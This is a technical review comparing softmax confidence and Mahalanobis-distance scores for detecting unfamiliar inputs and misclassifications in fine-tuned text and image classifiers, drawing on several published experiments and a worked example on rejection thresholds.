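One reason softmax scores can detect unfamiliar inputs is the arrangement of the classes. A cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights is lowest when the classes form tight clusters, equally far from the origin and spread as evenly as possible, with each class's weight vector pointing at its own cluster. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors is −1/(K − 1). A feature vector that doesn't point toward any particular class will lie near a boundary, where entropy is high. To test whether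 this arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit while holding its output weights fixed in various positions. Accuracy stayed around 99.5% in every position, but the network was good at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar only when the weights were evenly spread or learned during training.

The other property is that a deep network picks out features that distinguish the training classes and filters out the rest. An unfamiliar image has few of these features, or has them in odd combinations, so its feature vector tends to be short or to point between classes. Either one lowers the confidence when the classes are evenly spread. Pearce and colleagues ran about 100 million random black-and-white patterns through a digit classifier, and the patterns it classified most confidently had recognizable traces of digits.

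Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much different causes contribute to imperfect detection. Averaged over networks trained on five image datasets, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.884, and a density-based score on the same features had 0.926. They attribute the 0.042 difference to extrapolation and ambiguous training images. They attribute the remaining 0.074, up to a perfect score of 1, to unfamiliar images whose feature vectors coincide with those of familiar ones (feature collapse). This assumes that the fitted density is accurate, and any flaw in it would inflate the 0.074. With a network pre-trained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned, the average AUROCs were 0.995 and 1.000, so both gaps nearly disappeared.

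Fine-tuned text models appear to meet the condition on class arrangement. Podolskiy and colleagues measured the class centroids of a RoBERTa model that sorts requests to a dialog system into 150 intents (things a user might want done). The cosine between any two centroids would be −0.007 if all 150 were evenly spread, and the measured average was 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The lengths of the centroids varied by about 1%, and the average cosine between a request and its own centroid was 0.96. The centroids of an older convolutional network trained on the same requests were far from evenly spread, with an average cosine of 0.35 between them. These figures describe centroids rather than output weights, but the two were closely aligned in the image networks of Pearce and colleagues.

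The filtering condition holds less reliably for text. BERT-style models bound the length of their vectors, which limits how much shorter the vectors for unfamiliar inputs can be. Unfamiliar text also often contains the features that the classifier learned. For example, restaurant reviews use much the same words for praise and complaint as film reviews, so those words pass through the filter and a classifier trained on film reviews is confident.

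Pearce and colleagues limit their claim to training data with little ambiguity and to unfamiliar images from unrelated datasets. Intent datasets come close to meeting the first condition, but sentiment and toxicity datasets often don't. When many familiar texts are ambiguous, a middling entropy no longer distinguishes an unfamiliar contract from them, just as entropy did not distinguish many pictures of clothing from the ambiguous digits in Dirty-MNIST.

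### Requests that a dialog system does not support

Podolskiy and colleagues compared the two scores on three collections of requests. CLINC150 has 15,000 training requests in 150 intents, plus 1,000 test requests that fit none of them. ROSTD has 30,000 training requests in 12 intents and about 3,000 unsupported test requests, many of them vague or emotional. A coarse version of ROSTD merges the 12 intents into three. SNIPS has only seven intents, so they withheld some at random to serve as unfamiliar text and averaged the results over the splits.

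The classifiers were a simple word-count model, convolutional and recurrent networks built on fixed word vectors, and several sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. All were trained only on supported requests. The table gives the average AUROC over ten runs for detecting unsupported requests.

| Dataset | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, distance | RoBERTa, softmax | RoBERTa, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
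| CLINC150 | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| ROSTD | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| ROSTD, three intents | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.953 | 0.976 |

With RoBERTa, the distance score leads on every dataset, by 0.005 to 0.023. The margins are small because the softmax score is already above 0.95, which makes it hard to argue strongly that it misses unfamiliar text. The margins matter more at a fixed threshold. When both scores catch 95% of the unsupported requests in CLINC150, the softmax score also rejects 11.6% of the supported ones, compared with 6.8% for the distance score. On SNIPS the results varied widely with the choice of withheld intents, and with the convolutional network the softmax score was clearly better, so the distance score's lead depends on the features.

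After fine-tuning, RoBERTa's features for supported requests lay close to their intents' centroids, and hence near a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are intents. Podolskiy and colleagues split the squared distance into one term for each principal direction, ordered from most variance to least. CLINC150 has 150 intents, and for its unsupported requests, the terms after the 150th stood out from the earlier ones. This pattern did not appear for supported requests, in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, or in the convolutional network.

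These directions do little to distinguish the intents, so the softmax score depends little on them. Two other results fit this explanation. The distance to a single overall mean, which ignores the intents, detected unsupported requests about as well as the distance to the nearest centroid. Euclidean distance, which gives no extra weight to low-variance directions, did far worse.

The distance score missed some unsupported requests that were close in meaning to supported ones. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's message.

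### Where the lead shrinks or vanishes

The distance score needs enough training texts to estimate its covariance matrix. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) repeated the comparison with a RoBERTa model trained on only five examples per intent. The last column of the table shows the distance score with a corrected covariance.

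| Dataset | Softmax | Distance | Distance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| ROSTD | 0.921 | 0.851 | 0.944 |
| ROSTD, three intents | 0.930 | 0.714 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.902 |

Five examples for each of the 12 ROSTD intents make 60 feature vectors, which can vary in at most 59 of the 768 directions. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives zero weight to every direction in which the sample doesn't vary. These directions probably include the ones that Podolskiy and colleagues found revealed unsupported requests.

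When Talur and colleagues kept the same five-example training but computed the covariance from about 30,000 training requests, the AUROC on ROSTD rose to 0.99, so the features were not the problem. The correction in the table needs no extra data. It mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a small multiple of the identity matrix, so every direction has some variance. The corrected score has the highest average in each row, but on SNIPS its lead over the softmax score is smaller than the variation between runs.

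Large language models can produce useful features without any fine-tuning. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The distance score had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on unfamiliar texts from unrelated datasets. On unseen intents within banking or travel, it had 0.90 to 0.96, while the softmax score had 0.58 to 0.82. That gap is weak evidence about trained classifiers, because the softmax score used the probabilities of the first token of each class name in models that had not learned the task. After fine-tuning on one film review per class, the distance score failed, with an AUROC of 0.5, while a score based on the angle between vectors had 0.95. With one example per class, every training vector is its own centroid, so there is no scatter from which to estimate a covariance.

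Distance's lead over entropy can also shrink when the unfamiliar text resembles the training text. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) compared scores on PEGASUS, a model trained to summarize BBC articles. PEGASUS generates text instead of choosing a class, so its entropy comes from the probabilities of the words it writes. Distance had an AUROC of 0.97 for chat conversations and entropy had 0.87, but for CNN articles the figures were 0.63 and 0.60. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar articles, distance accepted 89% of the CNN articles and entropy accepted 79%, so entropy was the better detector at that setting. The distance score used the average of the token vectors. A method that learns which tokens to weight more heavily reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the CNN articles, so averaging had hidden much of the difference between them and the BBC articles.

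### Changes of topic and changes of meaning

Which detector works better also depends on how the unfamiliar text differs from the familiar text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish background shift, a change of topic or style that doesn't change what the labels mean, from semantic shift, such as the arrival of new classes. On 14 pairs of datasets, they compared RoBERTa's softmax score, its largest class probability, with the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model fine-tuned on the familiar text. Perplexity is high when the model predicts the words of a text poorly. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. For example, with film reviews as familiar text and Yelp business reviews as unfamiliar text, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.99 and the softmax score had 0.58. RoBERTa classified 94% of the Yelp reviews correctly,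 so much of its confidence was justified. A larger RoBERTa narrowed the gap on another pair of review datasets. The softmax score did better on both semantic shifts, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.60 on unseen news topics. These results may not carry over to the distance score, because perplexity measures the density of words, not of feature vectors. In the RoBERTa experiments of Podolskiy and colleagues, the distance score did better than the softmax score on unsupported intents, which are also a semantic shift. On background shifts, a classifier's features may lack the information that perplexity uses. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues, a classifier can show only whether an input leads to an atypical representation or an uncertain prediction, and a business review with familiar words of praise may lead to neither.

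## What experiments on text classifiers found

Four studies have compared the softmax score and the distance score on the errors of fine-tuned text classifiers, taking both scores from the same network. The softmax score ranks in-domain errors better on some datasets, the distance score is clearly better on others, and on many the difference is no larger than the variation between training runs. These results conflict with the common belief, which implies that the softmax score would be better on nearly every dataset.

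### Eight ambiguous tasks

In their 2023 paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues chose tasks with many debatable labels, where they expected density-based scores to do poorly. They fine-tuned BERT and ELECTRA, another pre-trained transformer of the same size, on eight datasets. They trained each model five times per dataset with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. Five of the datasets concern toxic language: ParaDetox, ToxiGen, Jigsaw, ImplicitHate and a collection of tweets. The other three are 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics), SST-5 (sentences from film reviews in five grades, from very negative to very positive) and Amazon reviews of sports and outdoor goods in the same five grades.

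Besides the distance score, the experiments included the density score used by Mukhoti and colleagues (DDU), which has a separate covariance for each class. The table shows the average area under the risk-coverage curve. Lower values are better, and values are comparable only for the same model and dataset.

| Dataset | ELECTRA, softmax | ELECTRA, distance | ELECTRA, DDU | BERT, softmax | BERT, distance | BERT, DDU |
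|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 15.3 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Jigsaw | 112 | 101 | 171 | 73 | 94 | 224 |
| Twitter | 887 | 913 | 915 | 897 | 933 | 926 |
| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 386 | 441 | 426 | 446 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 433 | 436 | 398 | 343 | 323 | 306 |
| SST-5 | 446 | 459 | 448 | 495 | 461 | 462 |
| Amazon | 3,529 | 4,693 | 4,711 | 4,050 | 5,097 | 4,819 |

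The distance score has a smaller area than the softmax score in eight of the 16 comparisons, three with ELECTRA and five with BERT. DDU has a smaller area than softmax in six. Only five of the gaps between distance and softmax exceed the sum of the two scores' standard deviations. Distance does better in three of these (ParaDetox with both models and SST-5 with BERT), and softmax does better in two (Amazon with both models). This test is strict because averages over five runs vary less than single runs, so some of the smaller gaps may also be real.

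On Amazon, the softmax score is much better than the distance score. Judging by their size, the areas are sums of the error rate over every level of coverage. Dividing ELECTRA's areas by the roughly 29,600 test reviews gives an average error rate among accepted predictions of about 12% for softmax and 16% for distance. Rejecting reviews at random would have given an average of about 26%, the share of validation reviews ELECTRA got wrong, so the distance score does help identify errors on Amazon.

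The result on ParaDetox is the opposite. Both models classify about 97% of its validation texts correctly, and the distance score cuts the area by more than half. The distance and softmax scores also flag different texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues print four ParaDetox texts that the classifier got right, of which two have a high distance and a low softmax score and two have the reverse.

All of these networks had a spectrally normalized layer before the output. In the team's 2022 experiments, this layer tended to make the softmax score slightly worse, so the table may be a little too favorable to distance-based scores.

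### Small training sets

Those earlier experiments gave the distance score its best results. In 2022, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested ELECTRA and DeBERTa, a slightly larger transformer, on three text classification tasks. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases; in SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They also used CoNLL-2003, in which the model labels each word as part of a name (of a person or place, for example) or as an ordinary word. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and CoLA 8,600. To simulate scarce data, the team kept only a tenth of the training data for SST-2 and CoNLL-2003, leaving SST-2 with about 6,700 sentences. The table gives areas averaged over six seeds, without spectral normalization.

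| Task | ELECTRA, softmax | ELECTRA, distance | DeBERTa, softmax | DeBERTa, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 22.3 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| SST-2 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 17.8 | 12.5 |
| CoLA | 49.5 | 41.7 | 64.1 | 55.3 |
| CoNLL-2003, by word | 6.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| CoNLL-2003, by sentence | 18.8 | 17.1 | 17.0 | 14.4 |

The distance score did better than the softmax score on all three classification tasks with both models. The softmax score was also less consistent on MRPC, where its area with ELECTRA had a standard deviation of 8.1 across seeds, compared with 1.3 for the distance score. Part of the distance score's advantage on MRPC came from having fewer bad runs.

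The paper also reports the share of all ordered pairs of predictions in which a correct prediction has a higher uncertainty than a wrong one. On MRPC with ELECTRA, this share is 2.58% for softmax and 1.88% for distance. The classifier was about 88.4% accurate, so a correct prediction is followed by a wrong one in 0.884 × 0.116, or 10.3%, of the ordered pairs. The AUROC is therefore about 1 − 2.58/10.3 = 0.75 for softmax and 1 − 1.88/10.3 = 0.82 for distance. The AUROC for distance is far above the 0.51 that the Gaussian model gives for errors between two classes four standard deviations apart. Either the classes in this network are much tighter than that, or many of its errors are on unusual texts.

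On MRPC, the advantage of distance scores seems to grow as a user rejects more predictions. The team plotted the accuracy of a system in which human experts correctly label every rejected text. When a fifth of the texts were rejected, accuracy was 94.7% with the softmax score and 95.2% with a distance score on a network trained with spectral normalization and a training penalty. When two fifths were rejected, accuracy was 96.8% and 98.5%, so the distance score left about half as many errors. By then, the softmax score has already removed the predictions with the most even probabilities, so the errors it leaves are confident ones, some of which must have unusual feature vectors.

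The distance score did worse than softmax on only one task, labeling single words, and only with ELECTRA. With DeBERTa it did slightly better, so the task alone doesn't explain the failure. The results by sentence are harder to interpret because the team combined word scores differently for the two methods, taking the largest distance in each sentence but the sum of the softmax scores.

### Sentence difficulty in several languages

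Khallaf and Sharoff also worked with a small training set, about 6,200 texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. The labels come from each text's level on the CEFR, a European scale of language proficiency. Texts at B1 (intermediate) or below counted as simple, and texts at C1 or C2 (advanced) counted as complex. The researchers fine-tuned multilingual BERT five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the texts for testing.

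The distance score ranked errors better than softmax by AUROC, with 0.75 against 0.65 in Russian, 0.67 against 0.64 in Arabic and 0.72 against 0.70 in English. These figures varied by 0.05 to 0.12 between test portions, so only the Russian gap stands out. AUROC is safer here than the paper's risk-coverage column. Lower values in that column are supposed to be better, but they range from 0.72 to 0.95, which is too high for average error rates of classifiers that are right more than 80% of the time.

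Other density-based scores gave very different results on the same features. The isolation forest, which scores a text by how few random splits of the feature space it takes to isolate it, had an AUROC of 0.73 in both Arabic and English. The local outlier factor had an AUROC of only 0.58 in Arabic and 0.55 in English. It compares the density around a text with the density around its neighbors, so a text in an evenly sparse region counts as normal. The gap between these two scores is larger than the gap between distance and softmax.

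A higher AUROC usually didn't make the distance score more useful for rejecting a few predictions. Khallaf and Sharoff measured how much macro F1 rose when the system abstained on its most uncertain predictions. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. In English, abstaining on 5% of predictions raised macro F1 by 1.9 percentage points with the softmax score and 1.4 with the distance score. The softmax gain was also slightly larger in French and Russian, the two were equal in Arabic, and the distance gain was slightly larger in Hindi. AUROC depends on how the score ranks all the predictions, whereas the gain from abstaining on 5% depends only on which ones it ranks as most uncertain. As on MRPC, the softmax score did relatively well when few predictions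 were rejected.

Khallaf and Sharoff then applied the classifiers to text from other sources, using sentences from Wikipedia and Vikidia (an encyclopedia for children) and a small set of Spanish news sentences, each in an original and a simplified version. Catalan and Spanish were not among the training languages. Macro F1 fell from 0.83 to about 0.68. The table gives the change, in percentage points, after abstaining on 15% of predictions, with the standard deviation across the five classifiers in parentheses.

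| Test set | Softmax | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| English encyclopedias | 2.6 (1.0) | 1.1 (1.1) |
| French encyclopedias | 2.2 (0.3) | 1.3 (0.3) |
| Spanish encyclopedias | 2.6 (0.7) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.1 (2.0) | 1.0 (1.2) |
| Spanish news | −0.2 (6.2) | −3.1 (8.0) |

The training data did not cover any of these test texts. The distance score only ranks them by how unfamiliar they are, but the user needs to know which predictions are wrong. For example, a long sentence about chemistry may be far from the training texts and still be obviously complex. The softmax score did better than the distance score on the English and French encyclopedias, and neither was dependable on the Spanish news, which has only 334 sentences. Averaging the probabilities from 20 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) did better than either score on all five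 sets, with a gain of 4.6 points in English.

### Medical records

The largest and smallest datasets in these comparisons both contain medical text. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, predicted deaths in hospital from 260,000 clinical records, and diagnoses from nine million records of outpatient visits in a large European city. In a third task, the model assigned hospital records any of 50 diagnosis codes, usually several per record. They also used five small Russian datasets to test the detection of depression or anxiety from a person's writing.

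Their measure rescales the area so that a perfect ordering scores 1 and random rejection scores 0. Higher is therefore better, unlike in the tables of areas above. The figures below cover rejection of up to half the texts. For hospital codes, the measure uses F1 instead of the error rate.

| Task | Softmax | Distance | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
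| Hospital codes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Depression, from essays | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

(The softmax column is softmax response. The paper also lists entropy, with −0.27 for deaths in hospital. That can't be right, because entropy and softmax response rank texts identically when there are two classes. The paper describes low entropy as a sign of uncertainty, so the authors probably reversed its sign.)

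On outpatient diagnosis, rejecting predictions by distance was no better than rejecting them at random. This is the strongest evidence for the common belief, and a lack of data can't explain it, because the team fitted the Gaussians to 300,000 records. The classifier chose among 363 diagnoses and was right about 72% of the time. Many of its errors were probably confusions between similar diagnoses for patients with ordinary records. The team trained only one network on this dataset, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between training runs.

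The softmax and distance scores perform about equally on deaths in hospital if the user rejects up to half the texts. Over the whole curve, softmax does better, with 0.55 against 0.49 for distance. On hospital codes, distance does better over the whole curve, with 0.24 against 0.10 for softmax.

The small datasets provide little evidence. Four of them have between 190 and 413 records, and the classifiers were right only 56% to 61% of the time on tasks with two classes. The standard deviations across seeds, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, are as large as most of the differences. On one of the anxiety datasets, the softmax score ranked errors worse than chance, with a value of −0.29. The depression essays are more informative because the classifier was 81% accurate on them. Distance did much worse than softmax there, but DDU matched softmax using the same features, so the features did contain information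 about errors.

### An early explanation from image classification

Before any of these text experiments, Ramalho and Miranda (2019) gave the usual explanation for the distance score's weakness in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*. They suggested that misclassified images are still close to the training set and that the network can't tell the classes apart. Their network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For detecting errors, softmax had an AUROC of 0.84 and the Mahalanobis distance to the centroid of the predicted class had 0.79. For detecting photographs from classes outside the 1,000, distance was slightly better, with 0.84 against 0.82. Consistent with their explanation, a score based on neighbors detected errors better when it used their labels. The average distance to the 200 nearest training images had an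 AUROC of 0.77, while the share of those neighbors whose label matched the prediction had 0.82. But the evidence that distance is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs was weak even here, because softmax was better at detecting house numbers and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Why the results disagree

Many of the small differences are due to chance. MRPC has about 400 test examples, and a classifier with 88% accuracy gets fewer than 50 of them wrong, so moving a few errors in the ranking noticeably changes the area under the curve. Chance can't explain the differences on ParaDetox or Amazon, where two different models agree and the gaps are several times the standard deviations.

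In the 2023 paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues offer a hidden shift between training and test data as another explanation. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish training texts from test texts by their ELECTRA feature vectors. Its F1 was 0.75 on Amazon, 0.69 on Jigsaw, 0.66 on ImplicitHate and 0.35 on Twitter, and at most 0.08 on the other four datasets. They took a high F1 as a sign that the test texts differ from the training texts, and argued that errors on such datasets come mainly from unfamiliar inputs, which density-based scores detect well.

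If the distance score works better where F1 is higher, it should do best on Amazon, which has the highest F1. It does worst there, with an area 33% larger than that of softmax, and best on ParaDetox, where F1 is 0.02. Across the eight datasets, the rank correlation between F1 and the ratio of the distance area to the softmax area is about 0.3 for ELECTRA, which is weak and in the opposite direction from what this explanation predicts. The same paper also attributes the poor results of density-based scores on some datasets, including Amazon, to errors caused by ambiguity rather than unfamiliar text. The two causes can't both account for most of the errors on Amazon, and the result fits ambiguity better.

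The F1 scores may not measure a shift, because the relative sizes of the training and test sets could produce nearly the same pattern without one. Suppose the logistic regression learned nothing and always predicted the larger set. The team trained on a tenth of Amazon's 207,400 training reviews, which is fewer than the 29,600 test reviews. If the logistic regression used the same reduced set, always predicting "test" would give an F1 of 0.74, almost exactly the reported value. For sets of equal size, always predicting "test" would give 0.67, close to the values for Jigsaw and ImplicitHate, for which the team sampled a tenth of the data for training and a tenth for testing. On ToxiGen and SST-5, the training set is about eight to ten times as large as the test set, so the logistic regression would never predict "test" and its F1 would be 0, as reported.

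The distance score can still improve relative to softmax when the input data shifts. In Ramalho and Miranda's experiments, softmax ranked errors better than the distance score by 0.06 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but by less than 0.01 on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Khallaf and Sharoff found no such improvement on text from new sources, but their tests changed the topic and sometimes the language, whereas damaged photographs keep their subject.

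Label ambiguity has better support. Amazon's grades have no sharp boundaries, and a plot of ELECTRA's feature vectors shows a smooth transition from very negative to very positive reviews. The Twitter test set consists of tweets on which annotators disagreed, and softmax is better there with both models, by 3% to 4%. A model's validation accuracy is a rough measure of how clear the labels are, which allows a broader check. This check leaves out Twitter, whose test tweets differ from the validation tweets by design. Over the other seven datasets, the less accurate ELECTRA is, the worse distance does relative to softmax, with a rank correlation of 0.86. With BERT the correlation is zero. SST-5 is the clearest exception, because BERT gets nearly half of its validation sentences wrong but distance is still better than softmax. Ambiguity can explain why distance does worse than softmax on Amazon,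 and probably on outpatient diagnosis, but it doesn't predict in general which score will do better.

In the 2023 experiments, distance tended to do worse relative to softmax as the training set grew, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for ELECTRA and 0.7 for BERT. Results from the other studies mostly agree. Distance was better on MRPC, SST-2, CoLA and the sentence-difficulty data, which all have fewer than 9,000 training texts, and failed on outpatient diagnosis, which has millions. The depression essays are an exception, perhaps because a few hundred texts are too few to estimate a shared covariance matrix, a problem Talur and colleagues found with five examples per intent. The datasets also differ in many ways besides size, and eight data points are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of those other differences.

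The length of training may matter more than the amount of data. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose the number of passes over the training set separately for each model and dataset. In two cases where ELECTRA and BERT gave different results, distance was better for the model trained for more passes. On SST-5, softmax was better for ELECTRA after four passes, and distance was better for BERT after 15. On Jigsaw, distance was better for ELECTRA after 13 passes, and softmax was better for BERT after three. On Amazon, where softmax had its largest lead, the models were trained for only two and three passes. The 2022 results for labeling words follow the same pattern, with six passes for ELECTRA and 12 for DeBERTa. But ELECTRA was also trained for 15 passes on ImplicitHate, and distance had no advantage there. Learning rates and batch sizes also varied, so the number of passes might not be the cause.

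A plausible mechanism also involves the separation between classes. A network trained for many passes over a small dataset can fit even the debatable labels. This moves the ambiguous training texts into one cluster or the other and leaves the region between the clusters nearly empty. An ambiguous test text that lands there then has a large distance, while the softmax scores are nearly all close to zero and rank errors less well. After two passes over 20,000 Amazon reviews, by contrast, many ambiguous reviews would still lie between the clusters.

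None of the text studies measured how far apart the classes were relative to their spread, or varied training length on a fixed dataset. Doing both on Amazon and ParaDetox would test the mechanism directly. If it is right, training longer on Amazon should reduce softmax's lead, and stopping early on ParaDetox should reduce the distance score's lead.

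## One rejection threshold for both kinds of failure

The simplest way to handle a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar text is to compute one uncertainty score and send every text above a threshold to a person. That person has limited time, so a score that picks out unfamiliar contracts lets ambiguous film reviews through unchecked, while one that picks out ambiguous reviews misses some contracts. Which problem is worse depends on how much unfamiliar text arrives and how often the classifier gets it wrong.

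### Three questions about one text

An operator might ask whether a text comes from outside the training distribution, whether its feature vector is far from the training vectors, or whether the predicted label will be wrong. For the film-review classifier, the answers to these questions can differ.

| Text | From elsewhere? | Features far away? | Label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed film review | No | Probably not | About half the time |
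| Restaurant review full of praise | Yes | Perhaps not | Probably not |
| Legal contract | Yes | Probably | Always, since neither label fits |

The distance score measures only whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows, mostly with experiments on images, how poorly this can indicate where an input comes from. In one experiment, a small network was trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on pictures of dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54.

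The same researchers estimated the best result that any score based on features could reach. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with features from a very large pre-trained network, this classifier stayed below an AUROC of 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes. The distance score did worse, largely because it included directions that didn't help. On four smaller networks, keeping only the most useful principal directions raised the distance score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made others harder to detect, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar data will arrive.

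An input can also come from outside the training distribution and still be easy to classify. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps. Their network correctly classified 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% of the photographs after the mildest change and 37.9% after the strongest. A detector that rejected all the mildly brightened photographs and none of the originals would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one, and would still accept every error on the originals.

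*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* includes one test on text, using BART, a pre-trained language model, trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, softmax and similar scores accepted more than 95% of the pairs from another dataset, SNLI. This is no better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar text. But SNLI has the same task and labels, so accepting its pairs does harm only where the predicted labels are wrong.

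### What an ideal score would contain

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, set out the best possible rejection rule for each task. Suppose that rejecting an input costs c times as much as a wrong label, with c between 0 and 1. For familiar inputs, the best rule is to reject when the largest true class probability is below 1 − c. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it is to reject when

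p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) < (1 − π) / π

where π is the share of familiar inputs in the traffic. This rule needs the density of unfamiliar inputs, which a density-based score leaves out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example in one dimension, where familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a variance of 1. The values −3 and 3 are equally improbable for familiar data, so a density-based score treats them alike. But 3 is about 55 times as probable under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, whereas −3 is about 3,000 times as probable under the familiar one.

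An operator who wants few wrong labels from mixed traffic needs neither rule by itself. The quantity to compare with c is the chance that the label is wrong, which the law of total probability splits into two parts:

P(wrong | x) = P(familiar | x) × P(wrong | x, familiar) + P(unfamiliar | x) × P(wrong | x, unfamiliar)

The softmax score estimates P(wrong | x, familiar). The distance score helps estimate P(unfamiliar | x), but that probability also depends on π, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Neither score measures the error rate on unfamiliar text. We can't estimate π or that error rate from the classifier's training data, because both depend on what people send to the classifier.

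### How much unfamiliar text it takes

An invented example shows how much the mix of familiar and unfamiliar texts matters. A classifier receives 1,000 texts, and a person can check 100 of them. The classifier is wrong on 8% of familiar texts and 50% of unfamiliar ones. In this example, the distance score rejects all the unfamiliar texts first and then familiar texts at random. The softmax score rejects only a fifth of the unfamiliar texts, but the classifier is wrong on 45% of the familiar texts that this score rejects.

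With 100 unfamiliar texts, the classifier makes 72 errors on familiar text and 50 on unfamiliar text. Rejecting 100 texts by distance removes all the unfamiliar ones and leaves the 72 errors on familiar text. Rejecting 100 texts by softmax removes 20 unfamiliar texts, which contain 10 errors, and 80 familiar texts, which contain 36, so 76 errors remain.

When 20 of the texts are unfamiliar, the classifier makes about 88 errors, 10 of them on those texts. Rejecting by distance removes those 10, and its 80 rejections of familiar text remove about six more. Rejecting by softmax removes about 45 errors, assuming the classifier is wrong on 45% of the rejected texts.

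| Unfamiliar texts per 1,000 | Error rate after rejection by distance | Error rate after rejection by softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 8.0% | 4.8% |

The two scores catch the same number of errors when about 90 of every 1,000 texts are unfamiliar. Above that, distance never catches more than four errors more than softmax, but when only 20 texts are unfamiliar, softmax catches about 29 more than distance. Distance's lead stays small because the model is wrong on 50% of rejected unfamiliar texts and 45% of the familiar texts softmax rejects, so both kinds of rejection catch errors at nearly the same rate. Distance falls behind when there are too few unfamiliar texts to fill its rejections, because it then rejects familiar texts that the model mostly gets right.

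If the unfamiliar texts are contracts, on which every label is wrong, distance does much better. With 100 contracts, it still leaves 8.0% errors, but softmax leaves 12.9%, and the break-even point falls to about 46 per 1,000. An operator therefore needs rough estimates of the share of unfamiliar traffic and the error rate on it before choosing a score, since the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text doesn't measure either.

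The example fixes the number of rejections. If an operator fixes the threshold instead, the number of rejections, and so the workload, will rise with the number of unfamiliar texts. A distance threshold that rejects 100 texts when 20 are unfamiliar would reject about 173 when 100 are unfamiliar, and the error rate among the accepted texts would still be 8.0%.

The assumptions overstate how well distance works on unfamiliar text and understate how well it can work on familiar text. On the outpatient diagnosis data used by Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, distance was no better than random rejection, as assumed, but on ParaDetox it ranked errors better than softmax did. A classifier like the one for ParaDetox could do well with distance alone, whatever mix of familiar and unfamiliar text it receives.

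### Image experiments that count both failures

Most joint evaluations use images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that researchers in separate fields evaluate uncertainty scores with incompatible measures, test them on few of the ways data can change, and often grade them on spotting outliers when the stated purpose is to catch wrong predictions. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve because it reflects the classifier's accuracy as well as how well the score ranks predictions.

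The experiments compared scores on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The tests used ordinary images, damaged images, and images from new subtypes of known classes or from entirely new classes. The table gives areas, as average error rates in percent, for vision transformers (transformers that classify images) trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Softmax | Distance |
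|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Noise, blur and similar damage | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

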